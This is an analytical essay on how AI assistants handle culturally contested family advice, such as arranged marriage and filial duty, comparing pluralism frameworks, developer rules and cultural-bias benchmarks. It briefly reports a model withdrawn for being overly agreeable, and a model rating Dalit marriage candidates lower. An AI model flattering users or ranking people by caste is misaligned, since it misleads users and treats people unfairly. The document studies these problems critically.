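An **Overton pluralistic** model gives all the reasonable answers, either separately or combined in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in politics for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The developer may also exclude some answers, for example on grounds of safety. The window is then

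*W*(*x*) = {all answers *y* that are reasonable for question *x*}.

A **steerable** model takes an extra input *a*, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value, and its answer to (*x*, *a*) faithfully reflects *a*. A **distributional** model matches a chosen group *G*:

probability that the model answers *y* to *x* = share of *G* that would answer *y* to *x*.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for giving advice and distributional pluralism for simulating populations or trying out surveys. A small calculation shows why. Suppose 70% of a community would tell the 27-year-old to accept the match and 30% would tell her to refuse. A distributional model tells her to accept with probability 0.7. If she asks twice in separate conversations, the chance of getting contradictory advice is

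2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Her situation is the same in both cases. If 1,000 women in her position asked, about 300 would be told "refuse", and there is no reason to think they would be the 300 with the strongest grounds for refusing. A survey researcher wants this variation, because 1,000 simulated answers should resemble the answers of 1,000 people. Narrowing the group to women with similar families would help somewhat, but the most relevant view is her own, and she is asking because she hasn't made up her mind.

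Sorensen and colleagues also found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant usually moves its answers away from the public's. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma and Japanese survey answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. This is a good reason not to use an assistant as a stand-in for survey respondents, but it doesn't show that the assistant gives worse advice.

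Overton pluralism suits advice better, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. If "significant swaths" of a population think a daughter must obey, that answer counts as reasonable unless the developer excludes it. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, which can make a weak view look as well supported as a strong one.

Steerable pluralism leaves open what a model should be steered towards. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both adapting to a culture and personalising for a user as steering. For a woman who disagrees with her community, the two can produce opposite answers. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) proposes steering a model less towards a country when simulated people from that country disagree. This is sensible for a country as divided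 over filial duty as Germany. But simulated people may disagree less than real ones, as Zhang and colleagues found with models trained on survey answers.

### One wedding, five answers

Suppose the 27-year-old's family has begun planning the wedding although she feels no connection with the man, as in the ten-country audit's arranged-marriage message. She has mentioned no threats. The table gives a plausible reply under each approach.

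| Approach | The assistant asks | The assistant says | It leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | "Could you say no, and would your family accept it?" | "You are entitled to refuse, and just as entitled to accept." | Whether marrying without early attraction is wise |
| Local norms | "What do people in your community usually do if they have doubts at this stage?" | "Many families expect affection to come after the wedding, and stopping gets harder as plans advance." | That romantic love is the proper basis for marriage |
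| Considered values | "If your parents would be equally happy either way, what would you choose?" | "You seem to want their trust and a husband you feel close to. Let's see what each choice does to both." | Its own ranking of love and loyalty |
| Relational autonomy and role ethics | "Who in the family would listen to you and could speak to your parents?" | "You can respectfully ask them to pause the planning. Being honest with them is part of being a good daughter." | That she has to decide alone |
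| Cultural humility | "What does marriage mean in your family, and what kind of help do you want from me?" | "I may be assuming things that aren't true of your family, so please correct me." | A recommendation, unless she asks for one |

These replies are mostly compatible. In a few sentences, an assistant could ask whether she can refuse, suggest pausing the planning and admit what it doesn't know. The replies start to conflict if she answers, "I could refuse, but it would break my father's heart, and I don't know whether my feelings are a good enough reason."

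An adviser who relies only on rights would have nothing to add. One who defers to local norms would tell her to accept if her community expects it. A role ethicist would count her father's grief as a real reason to reconsider, and a counsellor would help her explore what the grief means to her. An adviser concerned with her considered values would ask whether she could live contentedly with either choice. If her parents kept insisting, relational autonomy would support her refusal, while Confucian role ethics, following the *Analects*, would have her stay respectful and keep trying to persuade them.

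Honesty limits what an assistant may leave unsaid. Kazeev and Phan count an answer as dishonest if it is strategically incomplete to win approval, and they also reject deceiving users for the users' own good. An assistant may withhold its opinion of romantic love, but it can't hide from a woman considering an arranged marriage that she may refuse, even if her community would prefer that it did.

### If she fears violence

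If she also says she fears her father will hurt her for refusing, then from a human rights standpoint she can no longer give free consent, so this may be a forced marriage. Her "yes" is also no longer good evidence of what she values. On the relational view, her family ties are compatible with choice when she is free to disagree, and a family that punishes disagreement with violence takes that freedom away. Counsellors have a duty to help clients avoid harm, and they must not contact her relatives without her consent.

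Confucian tradition supports a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In a well-known story, Confucius scolds his disciple Zengzi for standing still while his father beat him unconscious. Confucius says a good son puts up with a light stick but runs from a heavy one, because letting his father kill him would make the father guilty of a terrible wrong. Under this teaching, a child is expected to accept the light stick, which a human rights lawyer would reject, but not to stay and be seriously hurt.

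Deference to local norms is part of this agreement only when it has outer limits. Leibo and colleagues could treat the threat as something the wider society forbids. If the community condones such violence, a strict relativist could only look for other local values that condemn it. Those values often exist, but her safety shouldn't depend on whether the assistant finds them.

The practical advice changes more than the theories do. The assistant should ask whether she is safe now, whether anyone reads her messages, and whether the family has set a date. It should offer to help her find a forced-marriage or domestic violence service and make a plan before she tells anyone her decision. It should stop discussing whether love grows after marriage. Asking an aunt to speak to her parents was good advice in the first version, but here it could alert her father, so the assistant should suggest it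 only if she is sure she can trust the aunt.

Overton pluralism can allow for the change, because the window of reasonable answers, *W*(*x*), depends on the question. "Accept and see whether affection grows" was a reasonable answer to her first message, but not to a woman who would be accepting out of fear.

### A floor of consent and safety

Since most of the positions agree about violence and disagree about much else, an obvious compromise is to require consent and safety everywhere and accept different values on other matters. Kazeev and Phan defend a version of this. Their AI would aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, it would adapt its language and manners, and also its recommendations where no external test shows one side to be right. They include the choice between individualism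 and collectivism among the matters on which the AI should adapt, and call career guidance that treats collectivist users as if they held individualist assumptions "incompetent, not principled".

Kazeev and Phan's minimum commitments cover accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, but not consent. Suppose a father asks for help persuading his unwilling daughter to marry, in a country where the pressure he has in mind is legal. An assistant could give him accurate facts, honest arguments and lawful tactics. Its help would also count as competent, because Kazeev and Phan judge success by the user's goal, and the user is the father. They would surely dislike this result, since they say their commitments keep AI from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. But those commitments allow it unless consent is added as a separate one.

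Human rights law is one source for that commitment. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests another, which is to anchor AI in values that at least don't preclude liberty and pluralism. Consent fits this description well because a woman who is free to refuse a match can still accept it and live by her family's traditions, while forcing her to marry takes away the choice. This argument won't persuade someone who values a daughter's obedience because it isn't optional. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence of their own floor comes from within a tradition, and the same is true of any defence of consent.

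### Pressure, money and disownment

A woman whose family locks her in until she agrees to marry has clearly not given free consent, but consent is harder to judge when the pressure is her mother's crying. One workable test is to ask what will happen if she refuses and whether she could cope with it.

| If she refuses | Has her family breached the floor? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
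| Her mother cries and relatives argue with her for weeks | Usually not | Help her answer them, and watch for escalation |
| Her parents stop paying her rent, and she has a good salary | No | Treat the money as a cost of refusing |
| Her parents stop paying her rent, and she has no income or place to go | Probably | Help her secure housing and money before she answers |
| Her parents say they will never speak to her again, and she supports herself | Disputed | Take the loss seriously and ask whether they have carried out such threats before |
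| Her parents say they will put her out tonight and keep her passport | Yes | Put her safety first, as with violence |

Financial dependence is not coercion in itself. Many adults live on their parents' money and refuse their suggestions without difficulty. Dependence becomes coercive when the parents threaten to withdraw the money as a penalty for refusing and the adult child has no other means of support. The same threat to stop paying rent can therefore be coercive in one case and not in another.

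Threats of disownment are harder to judge. Parents may decide whom they see, and a self-supporting woman can survive without them, so on a narrow view of consent she is still free to refuse. But if people are partly made up of their roles, losing her family means losing much of who she is, and the threat could be as coercive as the threat of losing her home. The minimum standard was supposed to avoid the dispute between individualist and relational ethics, but applying it here raises that dispute again. Surprisingly, the relational view may protect her more in this case, because it takes the loss more seriously.

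An assistant doesn't have to settle this before it responds, since it can require little evidence to ask a question and much more to recommend something drastic. If *F* is the cost of wrongly suspecting coercion and *M* the cost of missing it, acting on the suspicion makes sense when its probability is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that missing a forced marriage does 19 units of harm and that asking a woman an unnecessary question about her safety does 1. The assistant should then ask whenever the probability that she is being forced to marry is above 1/20, or 5%. Wrongly advising her to leave home might do 10 units of harm, which raises the threshold for that advice to 10/29, or about 34%. These numbers are invented, but for any plausible ones the assistant should ask about her safety early and be slower to advise her to leave.

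### Who sets the floor

Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor, explain each version and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a more formal system, in which rules that bind every community would need a supermajority. Where communities disagree, each could have its own rules for AI systems used mainly by its members, and a right to opt out of wider rules that conflict with its values. For values that are hard to quantify, community members would write assessments that regulators must answer.

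Such a system could easily fail the people a consent rule is meant to protect. If the threshold were two-thirds, a rule that a daughter may refuse a match would not pass with 60% support. The right to opt out also belongs to communities, so a community could opt out of the consent rule while a daughter inside it could not opt back in. This is the problem of minorities within minorities. The rule would protect dissenters only in communities that chose to keep it, where they need it least.

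Sorensen and colleagues discuss a different device, a jury whose members each rate possible replies. The developer combines their ratings *j*₁ to *j*ₙ with a formula such as

*w* = [(*j*₁^(1−*α*) + … + *j*ₙ^(1−*α*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*α*)),

where *α* sets how much weight low ratings get. Suppose nine jurors give a reply 9 out of 10 and one, who was forced to marry, gives it 1. Every juror gives a second reply 7. With *α* = 0 the formula is a plain average, and the first reply wins by 8.2 to 7. As *α* grows very large, only the lowest rating counts, and the second reply wins by 7 to 1. The mathematics makes the choice visible, but someone still has to pick *α* and the jurors.

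The outside commenters on Claude's principles have so far been a narrow group. Wimmer and colleagues counted 17 and found from public sources that all were based in the United States or Europe and none was a human rights expert. A jury on family advice would need people who refused an arranged match, people who accepted one and are glad they did, people whose families forced them to marry, and parents.

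### The eldest child who wants to move abroad

Even a well-placed floor leaves many serious dilemmas unresolved. In one of the audit's cases, the user is an eldest child with a career opportunity abroad. The younger siblings can't support the parents alone, and the parents say they will be fine, although the user can see them struggling.

The user is free to go or stay, and the parents have agreed to the move. Both choices therefore pass a consent test, so the test doesn't help the user decide between them. It might also mislead, because parents often say, for their child's sake, that they will be fine. An assistant that took their words as settling the matter would miss why the user is worried.

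Requiring everyone's consent doesn't settle the dispute. If the user needed the siblings' agreement before leaving, any one of them could keep the user at home. But staying affects the user at least as much as leaving affects the siblings, so it should need the user's agreement too. When both sides have a veto, the outcome depends on which choice the assistant treats as the default, and an individualist and a collectivist would disagree about that default.

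The other principles give more guidance. A role ethicist would give weight to the user being the eldest, but would also ask what the siblings owe and whether good parents would want their child to turn down the job. Someone concerned with considered values might ask which decision the user could still defend in ten years if their father's health got worse. An adviser who followed local norms would ask what other families do when the eldest works abroad, since many send money, visit and rely on a relative nearby. A counsellor would ask what this family means by "support" before assuming that it requires living in the same town.

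Overton pluralism is most useful here. The assistant can set out several reasonable plans, such as going for two years, delaying until the siblings can do more, paying for care, or staying and looking for a better job at home. For each plan, it can explain what the user, the parents and the siblings would each have to give up. It can also suggest asking the parents which tasks they can no longer manage, because they may find that easier to answer honestly than whether they will be fine.

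## What developers have written into rules and training

Assistants answer questions like the 27-year-old's, so their developers have had to take positions on some of these disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both lean towards letting users decide for themselves. This protects people from overbearing advice, but it works less well when a decision affects a whole family or when the user wants to decide something for someone else.

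### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) uses this question to explain how ChatGPT should treat high-stakes personal decisions. It says ChatGPT should help the user think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly agreeable version of the model earlier that year, and a model that gives no verdict has fewer chances to flatter the user.

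The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, includes a similar case in which a user is no longer sure they like their partner and asks whether to end the relationship. In the approved reply, the assistant begins with "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when the user's feelings started to change. In the rejected reply, it tells the user that merely asking the question shows the relationship is over.

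If ChatGPT gave the 27-year-old the approved reply, it would be right that nobody may marry her off without her consent. But "only you can decide" could also suggest that she shouldn't consider her parents' views, and the follow-up question is only about her feelings, not the other things she cares about. ChatGPT would suit more families by telling her that the final decision must be hers, then asking whom she wants to talk it over with.

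The rule doesn't work if her mother writes instead, asking whether to keep pressing her to accept. Replying "Only you can decide" would treat the daughter's marriage as the mother's decision. The assistant has to answer that the daughter is free to refuse. It should also give an answer if the user with the boyfriend had mentioned that he was violent. OpenAI's August statement covers neither situation.

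More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists and paediatricians, helped OpenAI write criteria for grading complex conversations. The company was also setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. These are sensible experts to consult about users in distress, but none of their fields specialises in how families in different societies make decisions. OpenAI's test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, but an engineer in San Francisco and a father in Lucknow might find different replies reassuring.

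### OpenAI's rules on morality and culture

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. A user or an app developer can override some rules, but others apply to everyone. The last column below applies the rules to the arranged match.

| Instruction to the model | Who can override it | Likely effect on the 27-year-old's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Support the user's ties to other people, and don't make decisions for them | No user or app developer | The assistant helps her think and doesn't try to replace her family |
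| Don't favour people on demographic grounds when helping with a decision | No user or app developer | It doesn't mark a man down for his caste |
| On moral questions, give laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance | Either, by asking explicitly | It describes several views of arranged marriage |
| Don't change position just to agree with the user | Either, by asking explicitly | It doesn't turn against the match because she sounds reluctant |
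| Ask questions when something important is unclear | Either, even by implication | It asks whether she is able to refuse |

The rule on moral questions has an exception for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should plainly call wrong. By that standard, the model should clearly condemn forced marriage but give a range of views on whether arranged marriage is wrong. The exception helps much less with a mother who cries for three weeks, because the hard part is deciding whether a violation has happened.

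Some of OpenAI's examples deal with culture directly. When a user asks about the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the approved reply explains why communities value it and mentions criticism on human rights grounds. OpenAI rejects a reply saying that modern courts should replace the jirga. In another example, a user wearing traditional clothes on video asks for dinner recipes, and OpenAI calls it presumptuous to choose dishes by guessing the user's culture. A model that followed this rule consistently would not adjust its marriage advice based on a user's name, such as Ali.

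In one example, a user's parents have grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late. The approved reply sympathises without undermining the parents' rule, and the worst one suggests climbing out of the window. The user is presumably a teenager, so the example doesn't show what the model should tell an adult daughter whose parents object to her plans. OpenAI later added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

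OpenAI promises that when it adapts its own products to a region, it will override only the weakest class of instruction, except where the law requires other changes. An Indian version of ChatGPT could be more formal, but it could not quietly drop the balanced treatment of moral questions. Companies that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one example that OpenAI approves, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A matrimonial website could presumably make the model speak for traditional families in the same way.

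The ban on demographic favouritism ought to stop such a website from ranking people by caste, yet GPT-5-nano rated Dalit candidates lower in the matchmaking audit. This may breach the rule, or it may fall under the exception for cases where the context requires a distinction, since the prompt asked for the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow its rules.

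OpenAI wants its models never to be "preachy". One of its examples of a bad reply lectures a would-be dog owner about puppy mills. In family advice, a model can preach by telling a woman that arranged marriage is outdated, or that she should be grateful to her parents. People notice preaching more easily when they disagree with it, so staff who share the assistant's assumptions may miss the preaching they agree with.

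OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends relying on instructions that users can change. The company argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for a huge number of people. It also accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments that greater intelligence can't settle. Both points are reasonable, but most people who write about an unhappy marriage haven't read the rules, and they won't ask to change a default they don't know exists.

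### Claude's constitution and its critics

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment and less on ranked rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, care about their long-term wellbeing and avoid moralising when nobody has asked. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards the user's autonomy. That guidance suits someone who wants to climb a dangerous mountain, but it doesn't settle the case of the eldest child with a job offer abroad, whose leaving would also affect parents and siblings. The constitution has no passage on what adult children owe their parents.

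Critics can point out that the constitution's list of values for Claude to weigh includes individual goods such as privacy and self-determination but few communal ones. Jeripity Venkata and Pourdavood both suggested that the constitution contributes to the slant in Claude's answers, but neither tested this.

One defence of the constitution is its section on pluralism, where Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. A woman who wants to please her parents is therefore entitled to help in doing so. The constitution's list of goods also doesn't determine how much each one counts, so community could still matter a lot in a particular case despite its short entry.

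The instruction to "help people on their own terms" answers the charge that Anthropic intends to spread individualism. It is less useful when a woman and her parents want different things, because Claude is talking to only one side and the instruction then favours that side.

Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter than either document and mostly list harmful outputs to avoid.

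### Asking the public

A company accused of imposing its own values on an AI system can ask the public which principles the system should follow. Anthropic did this in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, in the project reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants rated principles and proposed new ones, as *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes, and Anthropic trained a model on the principles that resulted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own principles. However, it objects that principles chosen by a majority govern the model even when people who rejected them are using it. The objection is stronger for users abroad, such as a woman in Lagos, because they do not belong to the public that was consulted.

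Other projects have asked people about specific situations instead of general principles. In Moral Graph Elicitation, which *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* also covers, a language model interviews people about what they value in a particular context. The first trial involved 500 Americans and included a question from a parent wondering whether to be tougher on a daughter who was doing badly at school.

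*Chain of Alignment* (2024) reports on two large online dialogues with a representative sample of Americans about how chatbots should handle mental health conversations. Participants suggested outcomes to aim for, outcomes to avoid, and values that should limit how the chatbot pursues them. Separating aims from limits would suit family advice. People might agree that a daughter should stay on speaking terms with her parents but disagree about whether an assistant may urge her to give in to achieve that. The dialogue produced more than 1,000 statements, and about ten participants voted on each. If ten votes split evenly, the margin of error is roughly 31 percentage points either way, so the raw votes on a single statement are weak evidence of public opinion.

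OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible replies to each and explaining their choices, in their native language if they wished. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to its rules, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

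The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because if it counts pairs of replies, chance alone would have produced 50%. It could also hide large differences between countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, so the total would still have been 80% if Americans had agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to represent India's marriage customs even if every question had been about marriage.

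Every participant also had to read English. In many families, this would admit the daughter and exclude the parents who proposed the match.

OpenAI found the largest gaps in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Family duty is not on that list, but this is weak evidence of agreement about it, because OpenAI selected the prompts and participants could object only to the replies they saw. OpenAI lists this selection as a limitation. It also acknowledges that disagreements among participants may reveal cultural divides that no single default can satisfy, and it left those for future research.

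An earlier OpenAI programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, paid outside teams to experiment with public participation. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) reports that many of the teams doubted the company cared about the results. It also criticises the assumption that participation should concern a single model and end in consensus. The 2025 project partly answers the teams' doubts, since OpenAI changed its rules. The project still produced one set of defaults for everyone, although the company says future work could define several.

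### How models choose among ten cultures' answers

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) tested what models do when several cultures' answers are available at once. It used 2,182 questions on topics including family, work and education. An illustrative question is how a family should share its responsibilities, which people might settle by merit, by age or by equality between the sexes. OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten one-sentence answers to each question, one for each group of countries in GLOBE, an international study of leadership and organisations in 62 societies. The answers did not name the cultures and appeared in rotating order.

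Rahman and Salam replaced answers that shared too much wording, and one human annotator checked whether each answer would seem reasonable in its culture. Seventeen models then had to pick one answer per question and justify it. Models with no preference among the cultures would have chosen each culture's answer 10% of the time.

| Culture the answer was written for | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
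| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic answer more often than any other. Cohere's Command R chose it 16.1% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 30.6%. The Nordic share was highest for family questions, at 23.9%, and lowest for lifestyle questions, at 15.6%, but topic made little difference overall. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the paper reports a link of 0.12 between topic and chosen culture, but its test statistic and 36,977 recorded choices imply a figure nearer 0.03.

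Rahman and Salam conclude that models keep Western preferences even when equally valid alternatives are available, but their results are more mixed. The models chose the answers written for English-speaking countries barely more often than chance would predict, and slightly less often than those written for sub-Saharan Africa. On family questions, they chose the Nordic answer about a quarter of the time. Their explanations also don't seem strongly individualist. They cited loyalty to one's family or group most often, in 38.2% of explanations, and equality between the sexes in 5.7%.

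A "Nordic" answer is a sentence that o3 wrote after reading a summary of Nordic scores from a study of organisations, so it may not reflect what Nordic people think. Perhaps o3 writes its most sensible advice when it is given those scores. If people in Cairo and Manila also picked the Nordic sentence a fifth of the time, the result would show good drafting rather than cultural bias, but the benchmark has no human choices for comparison. Its single annotator could hardly judge what seems reasonable in all ten groups of countries.

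The models' choices did not follow their developers' nationality. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, fell into different groups, while models from the same company usually resembled each other. This agrees with the earlier finding that Chinese models do not simply reflect Chinese values. But all the prompts were in English, and the researchers left out specialised reasoning models.

The test also requires a choice that a good adviser would often postpone. When someone asks how to share the care of a parent, the adviser needs to ask how many siblings there are before offering any of the ten answers.

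### Negotiating between two cultures

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, tried to produce a position two cultures could share. They trained eight models to answer like people from Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand, using about 150,000 synthetic answers based on the World Values Survey. If 70% of a country's respondents chose an option, about 70% of the training answers to that question expressed it.

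Two of these agents then negotiate. Each begins with a few guidelines that express its culture's core position. In every round, an agent proposes new guidelines and keeps the one with the highest score:

*U* = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty.

Consistency measures how close the guideline is in meaning to the agent's starting position, and acceptance measures how close it is to the other side's current guidelines. Novelty is 1 minus the guideline's similarity to the closest one the agent has already offered, which discourages repetition. Another language model measures similarity by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

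Each agent divides its support among several guidelines, with weights that add up to 1. The procedure looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weightings at which neither agent could raise its score by changing only its own weights. It stops when no new guideline would improve either agent's score. The result is two compatible sets of priorities, and the agents need not support the same guideline.

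This could go wrong on parental authority over marriage, for example, if the American agent starts from "Adults choose their own spouses" and the Iraqi agent from "Children should follow their parents' choice". The similarity figures below are invented.

| Guideline the American agent could offer | Consistency | Acceptance | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults choose their own spouses." | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 6.5 |
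| "Adult children should consult their parents and then decide." | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 7.6 |
| "Families should approach marriage with mutual respect." | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

Under the consultation rule, the daughter should listen to her parents but has the last word, which is a real compromise that a family could use. The sentence about mutual respect scores higher because it resembles both starting positions, and the formula gives no credit for telling people what to do. It achieves that resemblance by avoiding the question of who decides, so the daughter and her mother could both quote it, one to refuse and the other to insist.

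The published case study has the same weakness. Agents for the English-speaking and African-Islamic groups converged on respect for sovereignty, giving it weights of 0.62 and 0.61, and kept human rights as a secondary principle. That result might be useful to diplomats, but in a dispute about marriage, a similar one could put respect for parents ahead of the daughter's right to refuse. The method protects each side's core principles, whatever they are, and sets no minimum standard of its own.

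Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 457 contentious topics and seven pairs of countries. They compared it with open debate and with a simpler procedure in which each agent revised its answer after considering the other side's needs. Their acceptance measure, which is based on how unlikely each agent rates the other's words, averaged 84% for negotiation, 41% for debate and 39% for the simpler procedure. The published formula divides the final gap between the agents by the initial gap, so a higher figure should mean less progress. The paper treats higher as better, which suggests that the percentages are the share of the gap that closed.

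A second measure counts how many of ten basic values each agent kept from start to finish. Negotiation preserved 56% of them, compared with 50% for the other methods. Each culture therefore changed its position on more than four values in ten, which is a lot for an agreement meant to protect its core values.

When the American and Thai agents simply debated, their conclusions drifted towards the American position. Negotiation ended closer to the middle, which is the best argument for the method. An assistant that privately "considers both cultures" before answering might drift as the debating agents did. The researchers also used the negotiations to train the agents further to prefer the later, more conciliatory replies. After this training, the agents moved closer together, and both moved towards traditional values.

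Each negotiating agent represents the average views of a country, though, and most family arguments happen within one country. An Iraqi woman who disagrees with most Iraqis on marriage has little influence on the agent that represents her. Negotiation might help two governments draft a shared rule for AI systems, but it is less useful to the 27-year-old, who needs to work out what to tell her own parents.

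### Who has checked the newer methods

In 2026, the closest thing to a training method tested on personal advice was Anthropic's attempt to make Claude hold its position in relationship conversations. The published results do not include ratings by people from different cultures. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as many of its rules as possible. Such scenarios can show whether a model withholds a verdict on a break-up, as the rules require, but not whether withholding it helps users in Jakarta or Warsaw.

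The 2026 proposal would steer a model less when simulated people from a country disagree, so it relies on models to stand in for the public. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) takes the more promising approach of collecting cultural value data from recruited participants, using realistic tasks as well as abstract questionnaires. Such data could show when someone who supports filial duty in a survey would still tell a friend to take a job abroad.

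Recruiting people from the right country isn't enough. The daughter and her mother are from the same country, but a panel recruited online will probably include more people like the daughter. If developers train on that panel's ratings, they may describe the result as Indian or Nigerian advice when it mostly reflects what younger Indians or Nigerians who are online would say.
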